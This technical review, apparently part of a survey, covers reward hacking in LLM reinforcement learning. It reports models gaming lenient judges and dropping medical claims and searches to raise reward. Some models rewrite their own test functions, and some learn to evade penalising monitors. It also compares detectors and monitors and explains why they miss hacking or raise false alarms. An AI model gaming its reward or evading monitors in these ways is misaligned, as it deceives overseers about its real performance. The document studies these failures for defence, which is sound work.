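1. The model wrote four answers to each question.
2. The same model accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the solution.
3. An update made an accepted answer more probable relative to a rejected answer to the same question.

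The answers had to fit a short format that deliberately kept accuracy low by leaving little room for reasoning. A program then checked the model's answers on 1,319 held-out GSM8K test problems against the known solutions. The paper calls this check a "hidden anchor" because the judge has no access to it and training never uses it.

After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20% (averages over three runs). In five-round runs, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat. A monitor set to trigger when held-out accuracy fell would not have triggered at any point.

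The model missed out on accuracy gains while it gamed the judge. In a control experiment that rewarded exact matches with the known solutions, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with GRPO and frozen judges. Acceptance rose across 12 pairings of answerers and judges, but held-out accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Training the larger of the two answerers on true answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points.

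A model may need very few examples to learn a loophole. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge was built to accept every answer without a box around it. The model began exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers, an average of two per step. In a batch of 256 answers, two would raise the average reward by less than 0.01, so the reward curve would give little sign of what the model was learning.

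### How large the gap can get

The gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on two kinds of judging error. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting accuracy gives the reward-truth gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am$$

Since $f$ can't exceed 1 and $am$ can't be negative, the gap is at most $1-a$. It reaches that limit when the judge accepts everything.

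The results for an 8-billion-parameter model fit the formula. After self-play, its accuracy was 0.331 and its judge accepted 0.930 of wrong answers, so the first term is 0.669 × 0.930 = 0.622. The measured gap was 0.951 − 0.331 = 0.620, which is 93% of its maximum. The 0.002 difference between the first term and the measured gap implies that the judge rejected only about 1% of correct answers.

The limit is a problem for alarms that go off at a fixed gap. An alarm set at 0.25 cannot go off for a model with more than 75% accuracy, even if its judge accepts every wrong answer. When the 4-billion-parameter model was allowed to reason at length, it started at 83.6% accuracy on a related test. Self-play then produced a gap of only 0.086, although the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers. Engineers who audit accurate models should therefore track $f$ as well as the gap.

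They can also estimate the danger before training by multiplying $f$ by $1-a$, which gives the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. Experiments with higher scores went more badly wrong. In another test, which needs no training, a model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and its judge chose a favourite for each problem. The gap grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for the favourite of 16, while the share that passed hidden unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

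Neither test can predict which run will fail. In five self-play runs of a different model, Gemma-3-12B, all from the same starting point, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

### Why a panel of three judges didn't help

Judges from different companies might be expected to make different mistakes. To test this, the study had models from three families mark the 4-billion-parameter model's answers before and after self-play. These are the shares of wrong answers they accepted in one run:

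| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel (all three must accept) | 44% | 55% |

If the judges' mistakes were independent, the panel would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers after self-play. It accepted 55%, barely less than the 57% its strictest member accepted. The average over three runs was 65%.

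The explanation in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If the judges were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Here, all three accept about 36% of the wrong answers, nearly all of them plausible. As training makes more wrong answers look plausible, the judges' error rates rise together.

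When the panel served as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. Growing agreement among judges therefore doesn't prove that answers are improving.

### Why the judge should answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing and could accept the submitted answer only if the two matched. The judge could see the submitted answer in both cases.

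A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. This judge solved about 93% of the problems correctly, so if it were working independently, it should have accepted no more than about 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 71.9%, so the submitted answers were clearly influencing its solutions.

A judge that solved each problem without seeing the submitted answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when it served as the training reward. Accuracy still didn't improve, so using this judge prevented exploitation but didn't teach the model anything new.

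Engineers could also use such a judge as a monitor. It accepted about 97% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, so at 20% accuracy its pass rate would be about 20%, while the ordinary judge's was 94%. Comparing the two rates requires no known solutions, but it depends on the judge's knowledge of mathematics. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that couldn't solve most of the tasks did slightly worse when it had to commit to an answer first. The method also requires answers that can be compared exactly, so it can't be used for essays.

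Extra reasoning may explain part of the benefit. In the repeat with Gemma, the judge that solved problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256.

### A medical model that learned to say less

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, provide the clearest sequence of changes within a run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical texts and answer questions. A checker split each answer into separate claims and decided whether the retrieved texts supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. The main part of the reward was

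$$\text{reward} = \text{base} \times (1 + \phi)$$

The base score measured how well the answer matched a reference. $\phi$ was the average score of the claims, with +1 for a supported claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one, each weighted by the checker's confidence.

This formula favours answers that make few claims. If the checker is fully confident, an answer with four supported claims and one contradicted claim has $\phi = (4-1.5)/5 = 0.5$, while an answer with a single safe claim has $\phi = 1$. The base score gave some credit for length, but answers received all of it at 80 characters.

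With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the changes came in this order:

| Approximate step | Change |
|---|---|
| 50 | The checker's reward levels off near its maximum |
| 60 | Answers become much shorter |
| 110 | The model searches less |
| 140 | Text in other languages appears |

A smaller classifier trained on clinical text gave lower rewards, and none of these changes occurred in its run.

Fixing one shortcut led to another. Answers had shrunk from an average of 394 characters to 130, so the researchers added a penalty for very short answers. Length recovered to 216, but the model then made no searches in 98% of attempts. A bonus for searching brought the searches back, but answers shrank again to 141 characters. After the researchers limited the number of turns, 64% of answers were in Chinese, which the checker handled poorly. An instruction to respond in English stopped this.

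Ji and colleagues report answer quality only for finished models, so we can't tell when it fell, if it did. Those scores don't clearly show a fall. Similarity to doctors' answers was 0.538 for the untrained model, 0.591 for the one trained with the GPT-4o-mini checker and 0.600 for the one trained with the classifier. Word overlap, in the same order, was 0.191, 0.184 and 0.215. There was one run of each kind, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The finished model trained with the GPT-4o-mini checker still searched about once per question, so its scores may not reflect the late stage at which searching had nearly stopped.

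The sequence therefore gives no advance warning. If quality fell after the answers shortened, the levelling-off at step 50 would have been a warning, but checker scores were also high in a run without these problems. When the researchers paired the same clinical classifier with a different 4-billion-parameter model, it rated 85% of that model's claims as supported, close to the 86% in the GPT-4o-mini run. That model kept its format and scored 0.217 for word overlap.

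### How jointly trained judges collapse

A judge trained alongside the answerer can stop distinguishing good responses from bad ones. The most direct evidence comes from *Soft-SVeRL*, in which one model both writes responses and checks them against a list of requirements. Its reward is the share of requirements it marks as met. Without safeguards, the reward rose while the score on a separate test of instruction-following fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. The paper attributes this to the checker answering "yes" to almost everything. Once every response gets full marks, the answerer also stops learning.

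A checker can also start rejecting everything. This happened in *CoVerRL* to a model that checks its own answers and tries to correct them, when it was trained with a different method from the one the paper proposes. Accuracy after correction fell from about 45% to nearly zero, and the accuracy of first attempts then broke down as well. Training on equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers helped prevent this.

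*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a third failure, in which the judge gives everything a middling score. The judge scores programs between 0 and 1, and hidden tests show which programs are correct. If the judge's reward were one minus its error, a score of 0.5 would always earn 0.5. Guessing 0 or 1 and being right half the time would earn the same on average, so an uncertain judge would gain nothing by committing to either. Singh and colleagues therefore give no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the correct value, 0 or 1, so a score of 0.5 earns nothing.

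They also describe a drift toward empty answers, which can start when the judge trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong. Training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program guards against this.

The table shows the curves that each failure should leave. The last two rows follow from how the rewards work, not from published curves.

| Failure | Average score given | Spread of scores | Other signs |
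|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | Rises to the maximum | Vanishes | Measured reward looks excellent |
| Rejects everything | Falls to the minimum | Vanishes | Corrected answers get worse |
| Gives middling scores | Settles near the middle | Vanishes | Judge's reward stays moderate |
| Rewards empty answers | Falls toward zero | Vanishes | Judge's reward rises, answers shrink |

The pattern in the first row is the hardest to tell apart from success. Rescoring a fixed set of wrong answers with the judge would show whether it has become too lenient. But this test can't detect exploitation of a frozen judge, because its verdicts on old answers stay the same even while an answerer finds new ways to fool it.

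### Weak and strong judges compared with a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation every 25 steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies scored the same answers, but their scores did not affect training.

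The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge has started to credit it since the last measurement. For example, if the judge newly credits 100 equally important criteria and all three members reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
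| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In the weak-judge runs, training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test graded against doctors' criteria, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

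The first exploitation rates already separated the weak-judge runs from the strong-judge runs. An alarm set at 30% would have gone off at the first measurement in both weak-judge runs and never in the strong-judge runs. In the medical run, that would have been well over 100 steps before HealthBench peaked. This is encouraging, but the threshold was chosen with the results already known, and there was only one run of each setup. The alarm also requires three expensive models to mark every answer.

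Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper curve that needs the rubrics but no outside judge:

1. Give the model the rubric along with the question, and let it write several answers.
2. Measure the average log-probability per token that the model gives those answers when it can see the rubric.
3. Measure it again with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second.

The result is normally negative. It approaches zero as the model learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the curve closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. With the weak judges, the curve levelled off or reversed, while nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

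In the medical run, the curve peaked too late to serve as an early warning. It peaked at step 250, 50 steps after the HealthBench score did, and engineers can recognise a peak only once the curve has started to fall. The method also relies on the model writing good answers when it sees the rubric. The model did so here, but a model could instead learn to use the rubric to write answers that fool the judge.

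The strong judge didn't prevent all exploitation. The panel preferred the trained medical model to the original on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and little penalised errors or padding. The model's HealthBench score rose during the same run, possibly because HealthBench also uses rubrics. A held-out test can miss exploitation if it has the same weakness as the reward.

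### Which curve shapes recur

Reward saturated early in the mathematics and medical experiments. In some runs by Egashira and colleagues, an imperfect verifier also came to reward every answer. But reward becomes high and flat when a model masters its task too, so saturation alone doesn't establish exploitation. Exploitation can occur without early saturation, since reward under the weak rubric judge kept rising almost to the end.

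Answer length doesn't consistently rise or fall. It fell in the medical experiment, and the wrong answers that fooled the Qwen judge also became shorter on average. But medical answers grew to about four times their original length with the weak rubric judge, and nearly tripled with the strong judge while the panel's rubric scores were still improving. Answers can also get shorter because the model has learned to leave out padding.

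The spread of scores disappears when a judge collapses, but also when an answerer improves beyond the judge's ability without exploiting it. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a problem-setter and a solver with a judge that either stayed frozen or kept learning. The two versions improved at about the same rate for three rounds, then the frozen-judge version levelled off. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the judge no longer being able to separate good answers from bad ones. In their account, the solver had learned all it could from that judge, rather than found a flaw in it.

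Combining curves may be more useful than relying on any one of them. In the three Gemma runs that went wrong, the judge's pass rate rose and the share of answers cut off at the length limit went from 14% to at least 40%. In the two clean runs, the pass rate didn't rise, and the share cut off was 12% in one and 23% in the other. Engineers can measure both without known solutions, so they could treat a rise in both as a reason to audit. Five runs are too few to say how often that rule would miss exploitation or raise a false alarm.

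## How early do reward-hacking detectors warn, and how often are they wrong?

Reported lead times range from zero to thousands of training steps, but the longest come from a detector that starts with information about which outputs are hacks. Most tests count the steps from the warning until hacking becomes common, rather than until held-out performance falls. Few include enough healthy runs to measure the false-alarm rate, and most involve a single model trained against a fixed reward.

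A detector's recall is the share of real cases of reward hacking it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are right. If a detector raises 50 alarms, 40 of them right, and misses another 40 cases, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

### How researchers know when hacking began

Measuring lead time requires a known starting point. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL that provides one by planting a flaw in the judge. The training reward is

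$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score. The bonus $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a planted feature in the answer, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$. Because the researchers log the two parts separately, they can see how much of a rise in reward comes from the flaw.

They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed curves both exceed their thresholds: the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common step. For one flaw, which rewarded a particular format, the 12 estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443, so the onset can be uncertain even for a planted hack.

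Hacking emerged in six of eight runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, at steps 68 to 478. The more strongly the planted feature was associated with good answers rather than poor ones during the first 60 steps, the sooner hacking tended to begin (rank correlation of about −0.83 across the six runs). An engineer could use this association to forecast hacking, but only for a flaw already identified.

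Wang and colleagues also gave the logs to a language-model agent that could see the prompts, answers, scores and marking criteria, but not the separate parts of the reward. The best version estimated when hacking began with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six onsets. But the agent compares early and late checkpoints, so it finds the onset after the fact. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

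### Detectors that use curves

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, compare how quickly training reward and held-out reward approach their final levels. They model each reward as

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting level, $R_\infty$ is the final level and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the distance between the current and final levels shrinks. The coupling ratio is

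$$\rho = \frac{\lambda_{\text{held-out}}}{|\lambda_{\text{training}}|}$$

Suppose that over 100 steps, training reward rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and would eventually level off at 0.90, while held-out reward rises from 0.50 to 0.56 and would level off at 0.80. If both approach their plateaus exponentially, the rates are about 0.0069 and 0.0022 per step, so the ratio of the held-out rate to the training rate is 0.32. Ghosh and colleagues regard a ratio near 1 as healthy and a fall toward 0 as a sign of reward hacking.

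The ratio might reveal a slowdown before held-out performance falls, but it requires held-out tests. It also requires the final levels, which Ghosh and colleagues estimate by fitting curves to the completed run, so an engineer watching a live run would have to guess them. Each estimate of the ratio uses a window covering 45% of the held-out record, so a sudden change would take a long time to show.

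With four answers per prompt, two of their three models had ratios below 1 throughout training, which they interpret as hacking. But the reward came from checking final answers to grade-school math problems against known solutions, which leaves little to exploit. Overfitting to the training problems is at least as likely, and the held-out curves were sparse and noisy. The experiment had no planted hack, so it can't be used to measure lead time, precision or recall.

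Another proposal uses critical slowing down, which means that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Let $x_t$ be the distance of some measured quantity from its trend at step $t$. A simple model is

$$x_{t+1} = \phi x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $\phi$ is the autocorrelation, which measures how much of each disturbance carries over to the next step. If $\phi = 0.5$, about 3% of a disturbance remains after five steps. If $\phi = 0.9$, 59% remains. Near a tipping point, $\phi$ approaches 1.

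The blog post *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) applies this to the hacking rate and raises an alarm when $\phi$ exceeds 0.7. It reports 700 to 2,800 steps of warning and no false alarms. The test covered 20 cases, combining five levels of problem difficulty with four reward schemes. Hacking began in eight of them, and the reported recall figures imply that the alarm caught six. Both misses occurred when the reward depended only on the final answer, where the alarm caught one of three onsets.

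The method raised no false alarms in 12 healthy cases, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. Chauhan describes only one run in this part of the work as real training, and it lasted 50 steps, so the 10,000-step results may come from a simulation. The method also needs someone to label hacks to compute the hacking rate, and an engineer with those labels could set an alarm on the rate itself instead.

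Ecologists, who look for the same signal in lakes and fisheries, know that it can miss real transitions and give false alarms. A sudden shock can push a system past its tipping point without any slowing beforehand, and slowly changing noise or a leftover trend can raise $\phi$ in a stable system. Estimates from short records are also unreliable. With 50 measurements and a true $\phi$ of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.12, so roughly one estimate in 20 would exceed 0.7 by chance.

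### Detectors that test outputs

A good answer should keep most of its score when someone changes only its layout. The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, developed, checks this by rewriting each answer. Five versions change the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. Five others change the content but keep the format. If $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ are the average drops in score, the test computes

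$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An answer that scores 8, but only 7 after format changes and 7.5 after content changes, has $G = 0.67$. The test flags answers whose $G$ exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose using human labels.

The formula can give values of $G$ outside the intended range of 0 to 1 if a content change raises the score. In one of the paper's examples, the drops are 0.31 and −0.12, which gives $G = 1.6$. The content versions are also partly paraphrases, so it isn't clear why a good answer should lose points for them.

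Akter and colleagues tested their full system, which combines the rewriting test with two other detectors, on 1,200 examples from language models. They report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, which match the results for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Across all eight, precision averages about 72% and recall about 76%.

For reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots, the stress test changes features such as the physics instead of the format. Its reported precision is 78.4% and its reported recall is 81.7%, on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. An earlier paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gives the same two figures for a set of six detectors. Some of those detectors compare the reward with the true objective, so the figures don't show how well the stress test works alone.

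The warning reportedly came a median of three checkpoints, out of ten, before people started preferring the model's answers less than half the time. But this result appears to come from a detector that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, that correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over training. Measuring it at each checkpoint requires human ratings, which amounts to an audit.

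### Detectors that look for what a model has learned

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested whether a model learns to recognise loopholes before it regularly uses them. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs and rewarded it using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They measured its true performance with a complete set of tests.

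At each checkpoint, the model received a fixed set of hacked programs and three questions about each one: does it solve the problem, would the tests accept it, and, if it would pass without solving the problem, why? Two other language models graded the answers. The PRIME score, named after the paper's title, is the share of hacked programs for which the model did well on all three questions.

| Approximate step | Event |
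|---|---|
| 27 | The model becomes able to judge correctness |
| 47 | It becomes able to predict what the tests accept |
| 100 | The pass rate on the complete tests peaks at 0.49 |
| 103 | The model becomes able to explain the loopholes |
| 124 | The PRIME score passes 0.35 |
| 164 | Hacks reach 25% of programs and stay above that level |

Beigi and colleagues report a lead of about 40 steps, from the alarm at step 124 to step 164. But the pass rate on the complete tests had peaked around step 100, and it eventually fell to 0.12. Measured from that peak, the alarm was about 24 steps late. The abilities appeared earlier, at steps 27 and 47, but a model that was simply getting better at programming might acquire them too.

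The PRIME score gives information about later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate provides. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% if the PRIME score was low and 37% if it was high. However, Beigi and colleagues describe the threshold of 0.35 as a way to summarise their results, and their main results don't include precision or recall.

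They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes detected each ability a few steps before the questions did. But the researchers fitted them to data from step 200, after hacking was established, so an engineer watching a first run wouldn't have had them in time.

A fall in attempted hacking can also be misleading. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the function that tested their programs. For about the first 10 steps, the models often tried this but failed, because their programs couldn't pass the tests they wrote. Both models then mostly attempted the problems honestly until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests and succeeded. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model. An engineer who dismissed an alarm at step 15 because the attempts had faded would have done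 so about 10 steps before successful hacking rose sharply.

Wu and Tang also looked for hacking in the model's activations. They used pairs of everyday sentences in which one sentence described taking a shortcut, and averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction in activation space. They then scored each answer by how far its activations pointed in that direction. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen non-hack 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5). But the score rose along with the hacking rate, so it gave no advance warning.

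Reading a model's activations is unnecessary if the hack is obvious in its output. If a program replaces its own test function, a text search can find the replacement. In a small arithmetic experiment with a planted grading bug, a probe on the activations identified hacks almost perfectly, but so did checking whether the answer copied a number from the prompt. Probes are more useful when the text shows no sign of the hack.

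### Detectors that need extra experiments

The research group EleutherAI tried to detect exploits while they were still very rare, using a method called reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on exploitative programs, without any reasoning.
2. Have the copy write reasoning before its programs.
3. Give the opening words of that reasoning to the original model and let it continue.
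4. Count the exploits that follow, weighting each by the probability that the original model would write that opening, divided by the probability that the copy would.

Suppose the copy writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts, and the original model would write it once in a million. An exploit that follows that opening then counts as 0.0001 of an exploit.

The estimates were far too low early on. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was about 3 exploits per billion answers, while the rate in direct sampling was about 3 per 10,000. One reason is that most early exploits came without any reasoning about exploiting the tests. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning.

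The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used it to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of answers. The AUC was 0.90 using the first two checkpoints and 1.00 using the first three, while fewer than 1% of answers contained exploits. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negatives came from models that had not trained on exploits. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI calls the results inconclusive.

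SimHack makes its forecasts before training starts. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, simulate how often a model will solve each problem, hack it or do neither. At each simulated step, the program draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities for every problem:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha \odot S_t + \beta$$

Here $S_t$ contains the current probabilities, $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, $\beta$ adds the influence of the outcomes just drawn, including those on other problems, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to learn how outcomes affect $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then predicted when hacks would make up half of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers.

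For eight training plans that were new to the simulator, its predictions of the median onset of hacking were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Five real runs of each plan gave worse estimates, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, probably because onset varies a lot from run to run. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to help choose four new orderings of the training problems. On average, hacking began 96.6% later with these than with four standard orderings.

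The forecast predicts when a run will go wrong, not whether it will, so it has no false-alarm rate. It requires hacks that someone can already detect and label, and a new run that draws on the same pool of problems. It also defines onset late, when half of the answers are already hacks.

| Detector | What it needs | Reported warning | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling ratio | Training and held-out curves | None | None |
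| Rising autocorrelation | Labelled hacks | 700 to 2,800 steps before hacking | 6 of 8 onsets caught, no false alarms in 12 healthy cases |
| Evaluator Stress Test, language models | Rewritten answers and human ratings | 3 of 10 checkpoints before quality falls | 74.2% precision, 78.6% recall |
| PRIME score | Known hacks and extra questions | 40 steps before sustained hacking | None in the main results |
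| Shortcut direction | Activations | None | AUC of 97% |
| Reasoning interpolation | Known exploits and a fine-tuned copy | From the first three checkpoints | AUC of 100% on 16 cases |
| SimHack | Ten smaller runs with labelled hacks | Before training | 11.3% error in median onset |

Every method that gave a warning uses information beyond ordinary training curves. This fits the limit that Moya and colleagues proved for records without outside checks. The entropy-based alarms that Verma recommends need less information, but have no reported count of false alarms.

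### Why most alarms can be false

When few runs go wrong, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches most bad runs and fires on few good ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 runs go wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the bad runs but also fires on 10% of the good ones. It catches 40 bad runs and fires on 95 of the 950 good ones. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are correct, a precision of about 30%.

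In general, if a share $b$ of runs is bad, recall is $r$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, precision is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

If half the runs were bad, the same alarm would be right 89% of the times it fired. Researchers who plant hacks often test on sets where many or all runs go wrong, so the precision they measure may be much higher than an engineer would see in practice.

Alarms about single answers are also less reliable when exploitation is rarer. The Evaluator Stress Test had a false-positive rate of 6.2% on data where about 17% of answers exploited the judge. If only 5% did and nothing else changed, the share of its alarms that were correct would fall to about 40%.

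*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) reports low precision in a test where hacking was rare. Abahana trained small models with learned rewards and compared how they answered the same prompts at successive checkpoints. A change counted as hacking if the learned reward rose while an outside judge's score fell. Abahana then used a warning model to predict these changes from measurements taken beforehand. Hacking occurred in 6.6% of test cases. The warning model caught 30 of the 38 hacks (78.9% recall) but also raised 150 false alarms (16.7% precision).

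Even that result may be too favourable. Abahana split the data at random, so the same prompts and training runs could appear in both the training and test sets. The warning model could also see the earlier scores. An unusually high judge score is often followed by a lower one through chance alone, so some of these "hacks" are predictable even without any exploitation.

Checking a run repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check of a healthy run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, 20 checks have an 18% chance of producing at least one.

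Low precision matters less when responding to an alarm takes little work. In the example with 1,000 runs, stopping training at every alarm would interrupt 95 healthy runs. Auditing 100 answers after each alarm instead would take 13,500 checks and cover 40 of the 50 bad runs. Auditing 100 answers from every run would take 100,000 checks.

### What happens when engineers act on an alarm

A monitor's accuracy can change once its output affects rewards, because models can learn to avoid being flagged while continuing to hack. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems. All ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking. When the researchers penalised answers flagged by a probe or a language-model judge, most runs still ended in hacking.

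The study also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors with similar or higher accuracy. A real monitor tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake, which gives the model a pattern to learn, while random mistakes do not. Accuracy measured before training was therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would work during training. Several language-model judges did about equally well on a fixed test, but the models trained with them finished with different success rates, such as 12.7% with one judge and 19.4% with a more capable one.

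Wong and colleagues then redesigned their monitors for two other tasks. They lowered the alarm threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones and used a stronger judge. When the monitor was a probe, they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. In a medical task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The redesigned monitors cut this hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of training without the loophole. In a biography-writing task where the hack was to add false facts, the judge cut hacking by 86 points but the probe cut it by only 9.

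A lower threshold produces more false alarms, but here each one affects only a single answer. An alarm that stops a whole run needs a higher threshold.

The difficulty and order of the problems can also affect whether and when hacking occurs. On an easier set of programming problems, hacking occurred in 60% of unmonitored runs, compared with 100% on the hard set, and began about 70 steps later on average. Wu and Tang found that one of their two models never returned to hacking when the problems were easier. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier. This is likely because it leaves the hard problems for later, when honest attempts earn little reward. An alarm tuned to one mix of problems may therefore need retuning for another.

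### What would have to change in a multi-role loop

The experiments above train one model at a time. Beigi and colleagues came closest to testing a changing partner when they altered the reward partway through training. When they blocked two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one. It became better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began to use it more. If training phases lasted ten steps, as they did for Bullwinkel and colleagues, that lead would cover only one or two phases.

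When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. An alarm based on the score would have kept firing even though the model rarely hacked. But when they restored the loopholes 80 steps later, hacking passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In a multi-role loop, a high score could therefore mean that a role would quickly resume an old exploit if its partner became vulnerable again.

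Pu and colleagues and Li, Huang and colleagues measured possible signs of exploitation in loops with problem-setters and solvers, but didn't score them as alarms. To use the detectors above in such loops, engineers would need to adapt them:

- **Coupling ratio:** A role's final reward level changes as its partner learns. Engineers would have to measure progress against a frozen copy of the partner.
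- **Rising autocorrelation:** Healthy cycling can trigger this alarm. In the game with payoff $xy$, where alternating players take about 63 steps per cycle, $\phi$ is about 0.995 even though no tipping point is near.
- **Evaluator Stress Test:** A learning judge can change its scores for the same answer. Engineers would need to repeat the test on a fixed set of answers to separate changes in the judge from changes in the answerer.
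- **PRIME and reasoning interpolation:** Both rely on examples of known exploits. The examples go out of date when the partner fixes a flaw or develops a new one, so engineers would have to test them again after each phase.
- **SimHack:** The simulator assumes a fixed pool of problems and one learner. A problem-setter keeps adding new problems, so the simulator would have to model both roles.

Researchers could test these changes in CHERRL by letting the biased judge learn while keeping the clean judge frozen and out of the reward. The gap between their scores would then show when exploitation began, although the clean judge could have blind spots too. To count false alarms, researchers would need many healthy runs as well as runs with planted flaws.
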